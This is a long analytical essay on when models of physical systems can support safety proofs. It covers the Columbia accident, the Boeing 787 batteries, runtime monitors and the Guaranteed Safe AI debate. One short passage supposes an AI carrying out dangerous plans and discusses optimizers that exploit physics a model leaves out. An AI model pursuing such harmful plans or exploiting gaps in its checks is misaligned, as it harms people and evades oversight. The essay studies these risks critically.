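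*The Sandia Fracture Challenge* tested thirteen specialist teams' blind predictions of how a metal part would tear. Their methods ranged from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations at several scales. Their answers varied widely, and the organizers reported a "striking lack of consistency" between research groups.

Data on failure can also be scarce because people think the failure is impossible. The shuttle engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia had the Crater formula for the tiles and a similar one for the carbon panels on the wing's edge. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), nobody had tested the tiles with large debris because no one believed such debris could hit the shuttle. Engineers had calibrated the panel formula in 1984 with small pieces of ice, which they considered the only realistic threat to the panels.

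*Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), prepared while Columbia was in orbit, noted that foam had never been tested against the panels and described the impact on the tiles as "significantly outside of test database". The panel formula predicted that debris would penetrate at angles above about 15 degrees, and in one reconstruction the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that this would not be a problem because foam is softer than ice. They concluded that their assessment indicated a safe return, provided that a thermal analysis still in progress confirmed it. After the accident, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a panel. Warwick reports that it punched a hole 400 mm square, which surprised the testers.

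So there were no data for the conditions on which the crew's lives depended. But the formula had predicted penetration, and the engineers made the dangerous mistake when they corrected its prediction. The case supports the claim that models have the least evidence where safety matters, but not the claim that they err towards danger there.

Some models err on the safe side. Crater sometimes predicted damage from small projectiles that caused none, so a proof that used it for small pieces of ice would reject some harmless impacts but would be unlikely to approve a dangerous one.

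Other hazards have a limit that doesn't depend on the uncertain model. Suppose a crane holds a one-tonne load 5 metres above the floor, and engineers may know little about how its cable wears out. However the cable breaks, conservation of energy means that a load that simply falls reaches the floor with no more than mgh = 1,000 × 9.8 × 5 joules, or 49 kilojoules. Friction and air resistance can only reduce that. A buffer that absorbs 49 kilojoules therefore protects the floor, and engineers can test it by dropping a weight on it, which is easier than predicting cable fatigue.

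*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes limits of this kind for robots, with hardware that caps their speed, force and reach regardless of what the software does. These limits are modeled on the circuit breaker, which trips at a given current whatever a program was meant to do. Such a cap protects only against the hazards it covers, so a limit on a robot's force does not stop its battery from catching fire.

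Predictions have improved even for rupture. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* asked teams to predict the failure of a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities. Conventional machining could not have produced this shape, so it resembled the odd geometries that optimizers produce. The teams generally predicted overall deformation and failure better than teams in earlier challenges had. But they had test data for calibration, so the challenge tested their models on an unfamiliar shape more than in an unfamiliar regime.

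Outside the model's domain, the chance of harm can be close to zero when a conservation law covers the hazard, and close to one for a thin cylinder loaded almost to its classical buckling limit. A safety argument therefore needs a separate estimate for each way the design could fail.

### The critics and the framework's replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains a widely used software testing tool, so he is not hostile to rigorous checking. He objects that safety proofs only move the problem to the world model, and he would rather their proponents spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

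Moving a problem is worthwhile if it makes the problem easier, as with the crane's buffer or a cap on the Knudsen number in a gas channel. For a new steel that has to last 60 years, the problem hardly gets easier, because someone must still find out how the metal changes over decades, and the proof doesn't help with that.

In his essay, Dickson argues more broadly that proofs apply to symbols, that the models available for physical systems are rough approximations, and that data about a system's starting state are often unobtainable. His most useful example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing computer's design. This did not guarantee a safe descent, or even that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis he cites, software accounts for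 about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. The historical rate includes many early attempts, so it is a poor guide to a modern lander's risk, but the calculation again divides the risk into a part covered by proof and a large part that is not.

He also asks how anyone can know that a particular machine is the one the proof describes. A defence of the framework, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a specific system. Those methods can show whether somebody has swapped a design file or a chip, but not whether a cylinder is dented or a weld is flawed.

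Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies.

*The world model can include its own uncertainty.* A model need not predict an exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The later defence calls this being accurate without being exact, which is the idea behind a sound abstraction. For silicon, an engineer could replace the handbook conductivity of 148 with a range from 15 to 148. The verifier would then reject the 10-nanometre fin unless it was also safe at a conductivity of 15.

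This reply works for quantities that people know to be uncertain, provided someone has chosen a wide enough range. It can't cover a variable that nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest spreading belief over many candidate models, partly because learned models tend to be confidently wrong in new situations. But if every candidate leaves out the same effect, averaging them leaves it out too. Widening all the ranges to be safe will also make the verifier reject good designs.

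A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* goes much further, calling it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. That is too sweeping, because the limit on the falling load is both useful and sound. The same commenter says that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but the guarantee is conditional, and monitoring is a way to check the condition (as *Choosing designs for which the models hold* explains).

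Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Even plain testing depends on later objects and conditions resembling the tested ones. Writing the assumptions down lets outsiders challenge them.

Dalrymple and colleagues infer too quickly that if nobody can model a system well enough to guarantee some property, then presumably nobody can ensure that property by any method. A factory can fill a pressure vessel to well above its working pressure and see whether it holds. This uses the real metal, so it needs no model of the impurities and weld flaws. The test has other weaknesses, such as revealing little about fatigue after ten years.

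A test and a proof rely on different assumptions, so together they give more assurance than either does alone. Ord and colleagues make this point about independent arguments, which are less likely to fail at the same time. If a test in the worked example caught 95% of the harmful designs outside the domain, the unproved part of the risk would fall from one in a thousand to one in 20,000. No improvement to the proof could reduce the risk by nearly as much. But the test has to be truly independent of the proof. The test with dancers on the Passerelle Solferino didn't reveal the bridge's sway, perhaps because whoever planned it shared the designers' idea of how people load a bridge.

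Many of the scenarios that worry researchers involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated, dangerous plans. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that such an AI must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible, and people could build ones good enough for a safety proof.

This is the weakest of the three replies. An agent can succeed without an accurate model if it gets feedback and corrects itself. The defence of the framework itself mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and three imaginary springs were a good enough substitute. But a proof would need a certified bound on the substitute's error, and there is none. An AI's model may also predict whether its plan will work without predicting the side effects, and a safety specification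 is largely about side effects.

More importantly, the reply applies only to an AI that causes harm on purpose. A transistor can overheat or a column can buckle without anyone having planned it, so the danger is not evidence that an accurate model exists.

The defence of the framework sets narrower limits than some critics assume. According to that defence, the approach suits fields with a solid scientific understanding and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and applies only to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The failures that matter here can still occur within those limits on AI systems. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm, running on 1990s computers, exploited ordinary physics that the digital model of the chip left out, without discovering any new principles.

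## Choosing designs for which the models hold

An engineer can choose what to build, whereas a weather forecaster has to predict whatever weather comes. If nobody knows how one kind of structure behaves, the engineer can pick a kind that people understand better. A safety proof therefore requires a useful design for which some existing model is accurate, and a way to keep the optimizer among such designs, but the model doesn't have to be accurate for every possible design.

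### Writing the domain into the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification itself keep a system inside the model's domain. It would require that for every part of the design, and every condition the part may meet,

harm ≤ h and g₁ ≤ b₁, g₂ ≤ b₂, …

where h is the most harm people will accept, each g is a quantity such as the Knudsen number, and each b is its limit.

The 10-µm-wide gas channel has a Knudsen number of 0.0068 at sea-level pressure. This number rises as the pressure falls, so at constant temperature, capping it at 0.01 means keeping the pressure at or above 0.68 atmospheres. Suppose the world model predicts a minimum pressure of 0.75 atmospheres, and experimenters have found such predictions accurate to within 5% inside the domain. The real pressure is then at least 0.71 atmospheres, which keeps the Knudsen number below 0.0096, so the design passes.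 If the predicted minimum were 0.70 atmospheres, the design would fail, because the real pressure could be 0.665 atmospheres.

The model's own pressure predictions can show, without circularity, that the gas stays inside the domain if it starts there and its pressure changes continuously. To leave the domain, the gas would have to fall to a pressure of 0.68. Just before that, the model would still be accurate to within 5%, so it would predict a pressure of about 0.72 or less. The predicted pressure never falls that low.

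A verifier can do this arithmetic, but the figures of 0.01 and 5% come from experiments, which whoever writes the specification has to cite. Somebody must also measure the finished channel, because if it turned out 9 µm wide, the Knudsen number could reach 0.0106, which is above 0.01.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect people to understand a world model's domain best if engineers build the model by hand. Building it by hand may be impossible for a system that interacts with an economy or an ecosystem. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to reduce optimization pressure. A cap on the Knudsen number has this property, because a channel design that meets the cap gains nothing from a Knudsen number further below it.

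### Designing for verifiability

Omohundro made a related point in the comments under Dickson's essay. Critics of software verification often cite the halting problem: no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Omohundro answered that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems whose safety is provable. For example, a loop that counts down from ten certainly stops. He thinks this approach is also critically important for physical systems.

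Digital chips are a good example. In one long-used family of 5-volt chips, a gate that outputs a 0 must keep its voltage below 0.4 volts, but the next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 as a 0. For a 1, the output must exceed 2.4 volts, and the next gate accepts anything above 2.0. Up to 0.4 volts of interference can therefore get onto a wire without changing the result, and the next gate passes on a clean signal. Designers only have to keep the interference below 0.4 volts, not calculate it exactly. Thompson's algorithm didn't have to follow rules like these.

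Structural engineers more often add a safety factor, which is the ratio of the strength they calculate to the load they expect. In aircraft it is commonly 1.5. That would be enough for the slender tilted column, which lost a fifth of its strength and needs a factor of 1.25, but not for the thinnest cylinder in the NASA formula, which needs about 4.5. An optimizer that has to meet one fixed factor will tend to find the designs for which that factor is too small, so the factor has to grow with the model's uncertainty.

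### Drexler's exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler applied this reasoning to machines that nobody could yet build. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses machines with parts a few nanometres across. According to Nanotechnology Now, he calls the method "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering" in an appendix. He looks for designs so conservative that existing theory can show they would work, even if the theory is only roughly right about them. He doesn't need to model everything that chemistry allows. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, that his proposal does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object.

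One of these machines is a robotic arm that would put molecules in place. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives its size as about 100 nanometres by 30, and explains that heat would constantly shake it. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness K, the typical error in the position of its tip is

σ = √(k_B T/K),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, k_B T is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Nanosystems* proposes a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, somewhat less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

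| Stiffness of the arm | Typical error | Chance of missing by more than 0.1 nm in a given direction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 N/m | 0.01 nm | Less than 1 in 10²² |
| 10 N/m | 0.02 nm | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 2.5 N/m | 0.04 nm | 1 in 80 |

At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the permitted error is five times the typical one. But if the real arm were only a quarter as stiff as calculated, it would miss once in 80 attempts. An engineer who trusts the stiffness calculation only to within a factor of four should therefore design for 40 newtons per metre. The real stiffness would then be at least 10, and the engineer wouldn't need to know it exactly.

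The main objection is that one hidden mistake could make the whole analysis worthless. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such proposals, answers that a flawed design still helps if it leads people to find the flaw and a way round it. The survey repeats an example of Drexler's, a system with five essential parts, such as a motor and a vacuum pump, and ten plausible ways to make each. Suppose that each way has an even chance of working, independently of the others. One particular choice of five then works with probability (½)⁵, or 3%. But the probability that at least one way works for every part is

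(1 − (½)¹⁰)⁵ = 99.5%.

This is a good argument that some machine of the kind is possible, which was Drexler's question. A safety proof has to cover the particular machine someone builds, so the relevant figure for it is 3%. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Having ten kinds of motor doesn't help if the theory leaves out an effect that stops all of them.

The physicist Richard Jones thinks cell biology offers a quite different model for nanotechnology. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he sees difficulties but finds no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate the book. Nobody has built the arm, so its margins are still calculations.

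### Limits on how far a search may go

Engineers can also build caution into the optimizer. A trust-region search automates the old habit of changing designs in small steps:

1. Test a design and fit a simple model to its immediate surroundings.
2. Find the best design, according to that model, within a set distance.
3. Test the new design, and divide the real improvement by the predicted one.
4. If the ratio is close to 1, allow a longer step next time. If it is small, allow only a shorter one.

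Take again the invented design with a true merit of x − 0.05x³, which engineers had tested only up to x = 1. A trust-region search that measures the slope at each point, and starts with steps of length 1, goes like this:

| Step | Predicted gain | Real gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.13, so halve the step |
| From 3 back to 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

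After three steps the merit is 1.719, and the best possible is 1.721. But each step went outside the original range and needed new tests, so a trust region is of little use to a designer who can't test anything until the product is finished.

Limiting a design's distance from the training data requires no new tests. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* trained a surrogate on about half of 150,000 simulated cases. The study described each wing and its flight conditions with 12 numbers, each scaled by its standard deviation, and measured the average distance to the 20 nearest training cases. Candidate designs had to keep this distance below 1.38 at three flight speeds. About 95% of ordinary cases held back from training are below that limit.

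Of 16,384 candidate wings, 2,998 met every requirement, and dropping the distance limit would have added only 79. The limit excluded so few partly because the candidates came from the same ranges as the training data, which covered those ranges densely. A distance limit would exclude far more in a problem like WingBench, which has 38 variables and 4,000 examples.

The glider study also required each wing to pass under pessimistic assumptions about the surrogate's error, which ruled out many more designs. The surrogate consists of five neural networks, and their disagreement gives a rough idea of its uncertainty. Using 15,000 held-back simulations, the team found that they had to multiply this disagreement by about 3.3 for the bounds to contain all 14 relevant outputs 95% of the time. With the surrogate's best estimates alone, 9,409 wings would have passed, but the bounds removed two-thirds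 of them.

The team then settled on 20 wing designs and simulated each at the three speeds. All 60 simulations met the requirements, and in 58 every output fell within its bounds. Without the multiplier, the bounds would have held in only 10. For the wing with the least drag, the pessimistic figure was 29.8 newtons, about 10% above the simulated 27.2. Nobody simulated the rejected wings, so it is unknown how many were acceptable. The checks also used the same program that had produced the training data, and that program ignores the viscosity of air. They therefore show that the surrogate stayed close to its simulator, but they don't measure the simulator's own error.

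### Trusting the model only along the flight path

A wing meets some combinations of speed and angle on every flight and others never. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, designed the wing of a 65-gram glider together with its manoeuvres, and required a valid model only where the manoeuvres went. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with each prediction. At each step, their program

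1. calculates the best flight path for the current wing,
2. notes the angles and airflow conditions along that path,
3. requires a confidence of at least 0.6 at those conditions and slightly beyond them, and
4. adjusts the wing's shape and starts again.

They compared the results with and without this requirement for a short landing. NeuralFoil was trained on results from an older simulator, XFoil, so they checked it against XFoil.

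| | With the requirement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost of landing (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | Close to 0 |
| Typical error compared with XFoil | 3.5% | 13%, where XFoil gave an answer |

For the wing designed without the requirement, XFoil produced no solution at 92% of the conditions near the flight path. Nobody could build that wing as drawn, because its upper and lower surfaces crossed. The 17% of performance apparently lost by adding the requirement was therefore never available.

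Affinita and colleagues also ran a trust-region method, TuRBO, under the same confidence rule. Its landing cost averaged 230, compared with 184 for their own method over the same three starting shapes, and it found acceptable perching wings from only two of the three. It had time to try at most a few dozen designs. Both methods obeyed the confidence rule, so the comparison shows that trust regions can be slow, but not how well they protect against a bad model.

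The flight path also comes from the surrogate. If the surrogate predicts the forces wrongly, or a gust hits, the real glider may fly through conditions where the model was not required to be valid. The allowance around the path covers only small departures.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Instead of forbidding uncertain designs, an engineer can subtract a penalty from their scores:

adjusted score = prediction − c × uncertainty.

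Choosing c is difficult because a penalty that works in a small search can be too weak in a large one. In the earlier example with 900 familiar designs and 100 unfamiliar ones, the best familiar design scored 4.5σ on average and the best unfamiliar one 5.6σ, with typical errors of σ and 2σ. The familiar design wins if 4.5 − c exceeds 5.6 − 2c, which means c must be above 1.1. In the search of a million designs, the scores were 6.9σ and 9.8σ, so c must be above 2.9. A firm limit doesn't have this problem because it excludes every design beyond it, however high the predicted score.

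Uncertainty can also show an optimizer where to spend its checks. Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, designed patterned metal surfaces that block or pass radio waves in part of the band from 20 to 30 gigahertz. The reflected wave R and the transmitted wave T must satisfy

1 + R = T,

so they measured how far each prediction of the surrogate broke this law. On test designs, this measure tracked the real errors about as well as the disagreement among ten surrogates did. They then let uncertainty guide part of the search, and solved the full equations for one candidate at each step.

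| Search | Runs that succeeded, wave-blocking surface | Runs that succeeded, wave-passing surface | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only, all candidates drawn to the best so far | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate only, each candidate searching separately | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Guided by the physical law, with one full solution per step | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
| Guided by disagreement among surrogates, with one full solution per step | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
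| Full solution for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

Almost all of the gain for the wave-passing surface came from a simpler change, separating the designs. In the standard search, one overrated design drew all the others towards it. For the harder surface, full solutions during the search clearly helped. Uncertainty alone did not, since runs guided by it without any full solutions succeeded only 23% or 24% of the time.

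A prediction that breaks a physical law must be wrong, but one that obeys it may also be wrong. If the true values are R = −0.9 and T = 0.1, a prediction of R = −0.5 and T = 0.5 still obeys the law exactly.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that people be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model during use. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out how to do this for machines under computer control. They explain it with a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds m litres and now contains x. A controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, and acts again within ε seconds. It may choose any inflow up to

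f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

If the level changes at exactly the rate f, the tank provably never overflows. A real tank may have a leaking valve, so the software compares each new reading x⁺, taken t seconds after the last, with the model's value x + ft. Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive from the model the full set of conditions that the readings must meet. They prove that whenever the readings meet these conditions, what happened is consistent with the model and the safety proof still applies. When the readings don't, the software switches to a fallback action that the proof already covers, such as closing the inlet. In practice the comparison needs some tolerance, since no tank follows the equation exactly.

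Reacting only after a discrepancy appears can be too late. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, contains 95, and gets a new command every 10 seconds. The rule allows an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve adds 0.1, the tank will have taken in 6 litres by the next reading and overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a second check that assumes the worst deviation considered possible. If that is 0.2 litres per second, the controller may choose at most 0.3, and with the faulty valve the tank reaches only 99 litres. The check needs a known bound on the deviation, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible for a system that might depart from its model without limit.

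Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used the method in *VeriPhy* to generate verified control software and monitors, which they tested on ordinary robots. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies it in a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars.

Checking a model's predictions during operation suits vehicles because sensors can read a car's position and speed many times a second, departures from the predicted motion usually start small, and braking is often a safe fallback. In the model in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a system can recover if the fallback takes over as soon as the violation begins.

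Nothing comparable was possible on the *Schenectady*. A brittle crack in steel can run at about a kilometre a second, so it could cross a deck 20 metres wide in a fiftieth of a second, and no command can repair a broken hull. A monitor would also have had little to detect beforehand, because the stress in the deck was low and had been calculated correctly. A thin cylinder likewise hardly changes shape before it buckles. An overheating transistor is an intermediate case. Cutting the power is a good fallback, but a sensor beside a fin 10 nanometres wide may not register the temperature at the fin's hottest point.

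### Variables that nobody listed

All the limits on designs cover only the variables someone thought to include. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have met limits on span and steady wind load. The distance measure in the glider study uses the wing's shape and flight conditions, so a rubber wing would count as identical to a stiff one with the same shape. Training a program to recognize risky designs doesn't reliably solve this problem, since the classifiers in WingBench did no better than guessing on some of the wings the optimizers designed.

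Designing for verifiability has the same weakness when harm can happen outside the system. In the discussion with Omohundro, one supporter of verified software pointed out that people can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because nobody can write that bug into the specification.

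Runtime monitoring does somewhat better. If the modeller forgot a pipe that feeds a tank, water from it still raises the level, so the monitor can detect that something is wrong but can't identify the cause. This works only if the forgotten effect changes a quantity that a sensor measures, and does so early enough for the fallback to work.

### The price of staying inside

Limits exclude good designs as well as bad ones. In the chip-cooling example, capping the Knudsen number at 0.01 requires a gap of at least 6.8 µm. A 1 µm gap would actually carry 5.7 times as much heat as a 6.8 µm gap at the same temperature difference, so a manufacturer that ignored the cap would have a better product.

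This puts pressure on whoever sets the limit to relax it, and when a limit works, there are no failures to show that it is needed. Bridge designers came to regard Roebling's stiffening trusses as unnecessary for that reason. The model adds to the pressure by overstating the performance of designs outside the limit. By Fourier's law, narrowing the gap from 6.8 µm to 100 nm improves cooling 68-fold, but the corrected figure is 22-fold. Anyone deciding whether to relax a limit should therefore heavily discount the model's scores for designs beyond it. Even so, a 22-fold improvement is a strong reason to measure what happens in the narrower gap.

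## Extending a model to cover a new design

Suppose a manufacturer wants the 100-nanometre air gap because it cools much better. Engineers cannot assume that Fourier's law is accurate in such a gap, so they need another reason to trust predictions about the gap. They can estimate the error in Fourier's law from errors they have measured elsewhere, rely on a law that still holds under the new conditions, or collect new data.

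### Extrapolating the error

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) describes in full the method that they later applied to the rocket nozzle. Their example is a wind tunnel that runs at eight times the speed of sound. Air from a hot, high-pressure reservoir cools sharply as it expands through a nozzle, and below 80 kelvin it can condense, which spoils the flow and may damage whatever is in the tunnel. The operators want a reservoir pressure of 20 megapascals (MPa) but have measurements only at 7, 10 and 12 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf invented these measurements too, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds.

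The procedure goes like this:

1. Let the inputs vary as they do in reality. The reservoir's temperature varies from run to run around 1,200 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 40, so the model predicts a distribution of temperatures in the tunnel.
2. Measure the mismatch at each tested pressure. For every temperature, plot the fraction of predictions below it, and do the same for the measurements. The mismatch d is the area between the two curves. If the measurements were simply 3 kelvin colder throughout, d would be 3 kelvin.
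3. Fit how the mismatch varies with pressure. It is 3.1 kelvin at 7 MPa, 2.89 at 10 and 2.8 at 12. The best straight line, d = 3.518 − 0.0608p, gives 2.30 kelvin at 20 MPa.
4. Add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit. Here it is 0.97 kelvin, which brings the estimated error to 3.27.
5. Widen the predicted distribution by 3.27 kelvin on both sides, and by another 0.86 for inexact computation.

Run-to-run variation alone gives at most a 2% or 3% chance that the air falls below 80 kelvin. After the widening, the chance could be anything from zero to 25%. Roy and Oberkampf conclude that the operators should make the reservoir hotter. On the same figures, heating it by another 40 kelvin would reduce the upper limit from 25% to about 5%.

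They prefer this procedure to recalibrating the model until it fits the tests, because recalibration hides the mismatch from whoever makes the decision.

The margin in step 4 comes from a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next measured mismatch 95% of the time if the straight line is right. With N tests at pressures pᵢ, whose average is p̄, its half-width is

t·s·√(1 + 1/N + (p − p̄)²/Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²).

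Here s is the scatter of the points about the line, and t allows for the small number of points; for three points, it is 12.7. The last term makes the margin grow with distance from the tests, from 0.4 kelvin at 12 MPa to 0.97 kelvin at 20 MPa. At 58 MPa the fitted line reaches zero, which would imply that the model has no error there, so the estimated error consists only of the 4.2 kelvin margin.

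As with the rocket nozzle, the margin doesn't allow for effects that first appear outside the tested range, and the wind tunnel may have one. The slow layer of air along its walls flows smoothly in all three tests but may be turbulent at 20 MPa. A turbulent layer is thicker and would reduce the tunnel's effective radius from 14 centimetres to 13. The air would then be about 5 kelvin warmer, according to the standard formulas for nozzle flow.

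The extra warmth is harmless here because the danger is low temperature. But 5 kelvin is more than the total error the procedure estimated from the tests, and no fit to smooth-flow tests could have revealed this difference. Roy and Oberkampf included it because they already knew about turbulence. They calculated one radius for smooth flow and another for turbulent flow, then ran the model for the whole range between the two.

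The procedure also works only for quantities measured in the tests. For example, temperature measurements can't be used to estimate the model's error in the force on a wing.

### Letting a reliable law carry the prediction

In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) ask when extrapolation is justified. They observe that a physical model usually combines an undisputed law with less reliable parts fitted to data. For a building, the law is the balance of forces, and the less reliable part is a formula for how the material responds to stretching. Even if a new building is taller than any before it, the engineer is extrapolating only the balance of forces, which needs no further testing, as long as the strain and temperature in every beam stay within the range of the material tests.

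They attach the uncertainty to the unreliable part of the model, where the error arises, whereas Roy and Oberkampf attach it to the final answer. The uncertainty then propagates through the reliable law to any quantity the model can calculate, including ones nobody has measured.

They demonstrate this with a weight on a spring, slowed by a damper. The equation of motion is

ma = −kx − cv,

where m is the mass, a its acceleration, x its distance from rest and v its speed. Newton's law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration, is the reliable part. The less reliable parts are the spring force kx and the damping force cv. The modeller has position readings, one per second, for masses of 1 and 2 released from x = 4, and wants the top speed of a mass of 5. In the simulated "real" system, the damper's fluid warms up and resists less as it moves, so c isn't actually constant.

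Fitting the equation to the readings for a mass of 1 gives k ≈ 2.95 and c ≈ 0.8. With those values, it predicts these top speeds:

| Mass | Readings available? | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 8.2 |
| 1 | Yes | 5.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 3.8 |
| 5 | No | 2.6 |

Masses of 5 and 0.2 both differ from 1 by a factor of five, but only the mass of 0.2 takes the damper outside its tested range of speeds. The damper then moves much faster than it did in the tests, and the prediction depends on how it behaves at those untested speeds. With a mass of 5, the damper moves more slowly than it did in the tests and stays within the tested range. The prediction for this mass also depends little on the damper, since a 10% error in c changes the top speed by only 1.4%.

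Whether the modeller may extrapolate depends on what the modeller knows about the damper. Oliver and colleagues compare three cases:

- A modeller who trusts the equation finds that it misses several readings by far more than the measurement noise can explain. The misses are small, but without an explanation for them nobody can say how large they would be at a mass of 5.
- A modeller who knows that the damping formula is wrong, but not why, can let c vary at random until the predictions cover the readings. This still gives no reason to think that the same variation will be enough at a mass of 5.
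- A modeller who has noticed that the damper gets warm can reason that a heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should warm less and c should vary less. The readings support this. The standard deviation of c needed to fit them falls from 0.041 at a mass of 1 to 0.023 at a mass of 2.

Only the last modeller can justify a prediction for a mass of 5, and the true speed fell within the predicted range. One success with a toy system is weak evidence that the method works in general. But the example does show that the justification came from the last modeller's physical explanation of the error, because the previous modeller had the same equation, readings and statistical treatment of c but no such explanation.

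NASA's evolved antennas met the condition that Oliver and colleagues set. The 10-nanometre silicon fin does not, because modelling it means using the handbook conductivity, a fitted value, outside its range.

Tests of separate parts can miss an effect that appears only when the parts work together. Oliver and colleagues therefore recommend a pyramid of tests, with many cheap tests of single parts at the base and a few expensive tests of the complete system at the top. They admit that if an unrecognized effect changes none of the test results, their method won't detect it.

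### The batteries of the Boeing 787

When an aircraft has a feature that the US safety rules did not anticipate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes extra rules for it, called special conditions. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) cover the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The existing battery rules dated from 1965, and the agency had already extended them in the 1970s after nickel-cadmium batteries began to cause fires. Lithium-ion batteries added new hazards because they can contain a flammable liquid and are more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat keeps raising its temperature.

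The FAA set nine conditions, one of which required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". This was a sound safety specification because it described the failure that later occurred. The agency still sets such conditions, for example in its *Special Conditions* for lithium batteries that Honeywell is adding to Boeing 757s.

Boeing then had to show that the batteries met the conditions. It estimated that a cell would vent, or release hot gas and smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within nine days, one at a gate in Boston and one in flight over Japan. The US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), notes that the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report*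 (2014) counts three failures by January 2014, in less than 250,000 hours.

| | Rate of cell venting | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's prediction | 1 in 10 million flight hours | |
| First two events | At least 1 in 26,000 | At least 385 times as high |
| All three events | At least 1 in 83,000 | At least 120 times as high |

Two or three events give only a rough estimate of the rate. But if Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000.

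The prediction was based on industrial equipment. GS Yuasa, the battery's maker, had about 14,000 similar cells in use, and none had failed. The sample size was probably not the main problem. If each cell had run for a year, the total would be 123 million hours. After n hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. This upper limit is one failure per 41 million hours for a cell and one per 5 million hours for a battery of eight cells, which is close to Boeing's figure.

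The weak step was applying the failure rate of industrial batteries to an aircraft. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the loads and operating environments of the industrial and aircraft batteries. The aircraft's batteries go through changes in altitude and supply very large currents to start the auxiliary engine. A statistical margin calculated from the industrial cells can't account for these differences. Manufacturing may also have contributed, since investigators saw that welding at the factory could leave debris in the cells.

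Boeing also took the battery's maximum operating temperature, 70 °C, from the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. The investigators found that the lithium-ion cells started to heat themselves at 62 °C.

Boeing's other mistake was to assume that a failure would stay in one cell. In 2006 GS Yuasa had driven a steel nail into one cell of a development battery to short-circuit it. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but didn't vent. Investigators repeated this kind of test after the failures:

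| Who ran the test | Battery case connected to a ground wire, as in the aircraft? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10 to 15 °C | No |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30 °C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |
| US investigators | No | 70 °C | Yes |

The Japanese investigators think that in the battery that failed over Japan, the first cell swelled until it touched a metal bar inside the case. With the ground wire attached, a large current could then flow through the case, and the resulting electric arcs helped to overheat the other cells. The battery in the 2006 test had no ground wire, so the test left out this effect. The table has only one battery per row, so it can't show exactly how much each condition contributes, but it shows that the original test covered neither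 of the dangerous conditions.

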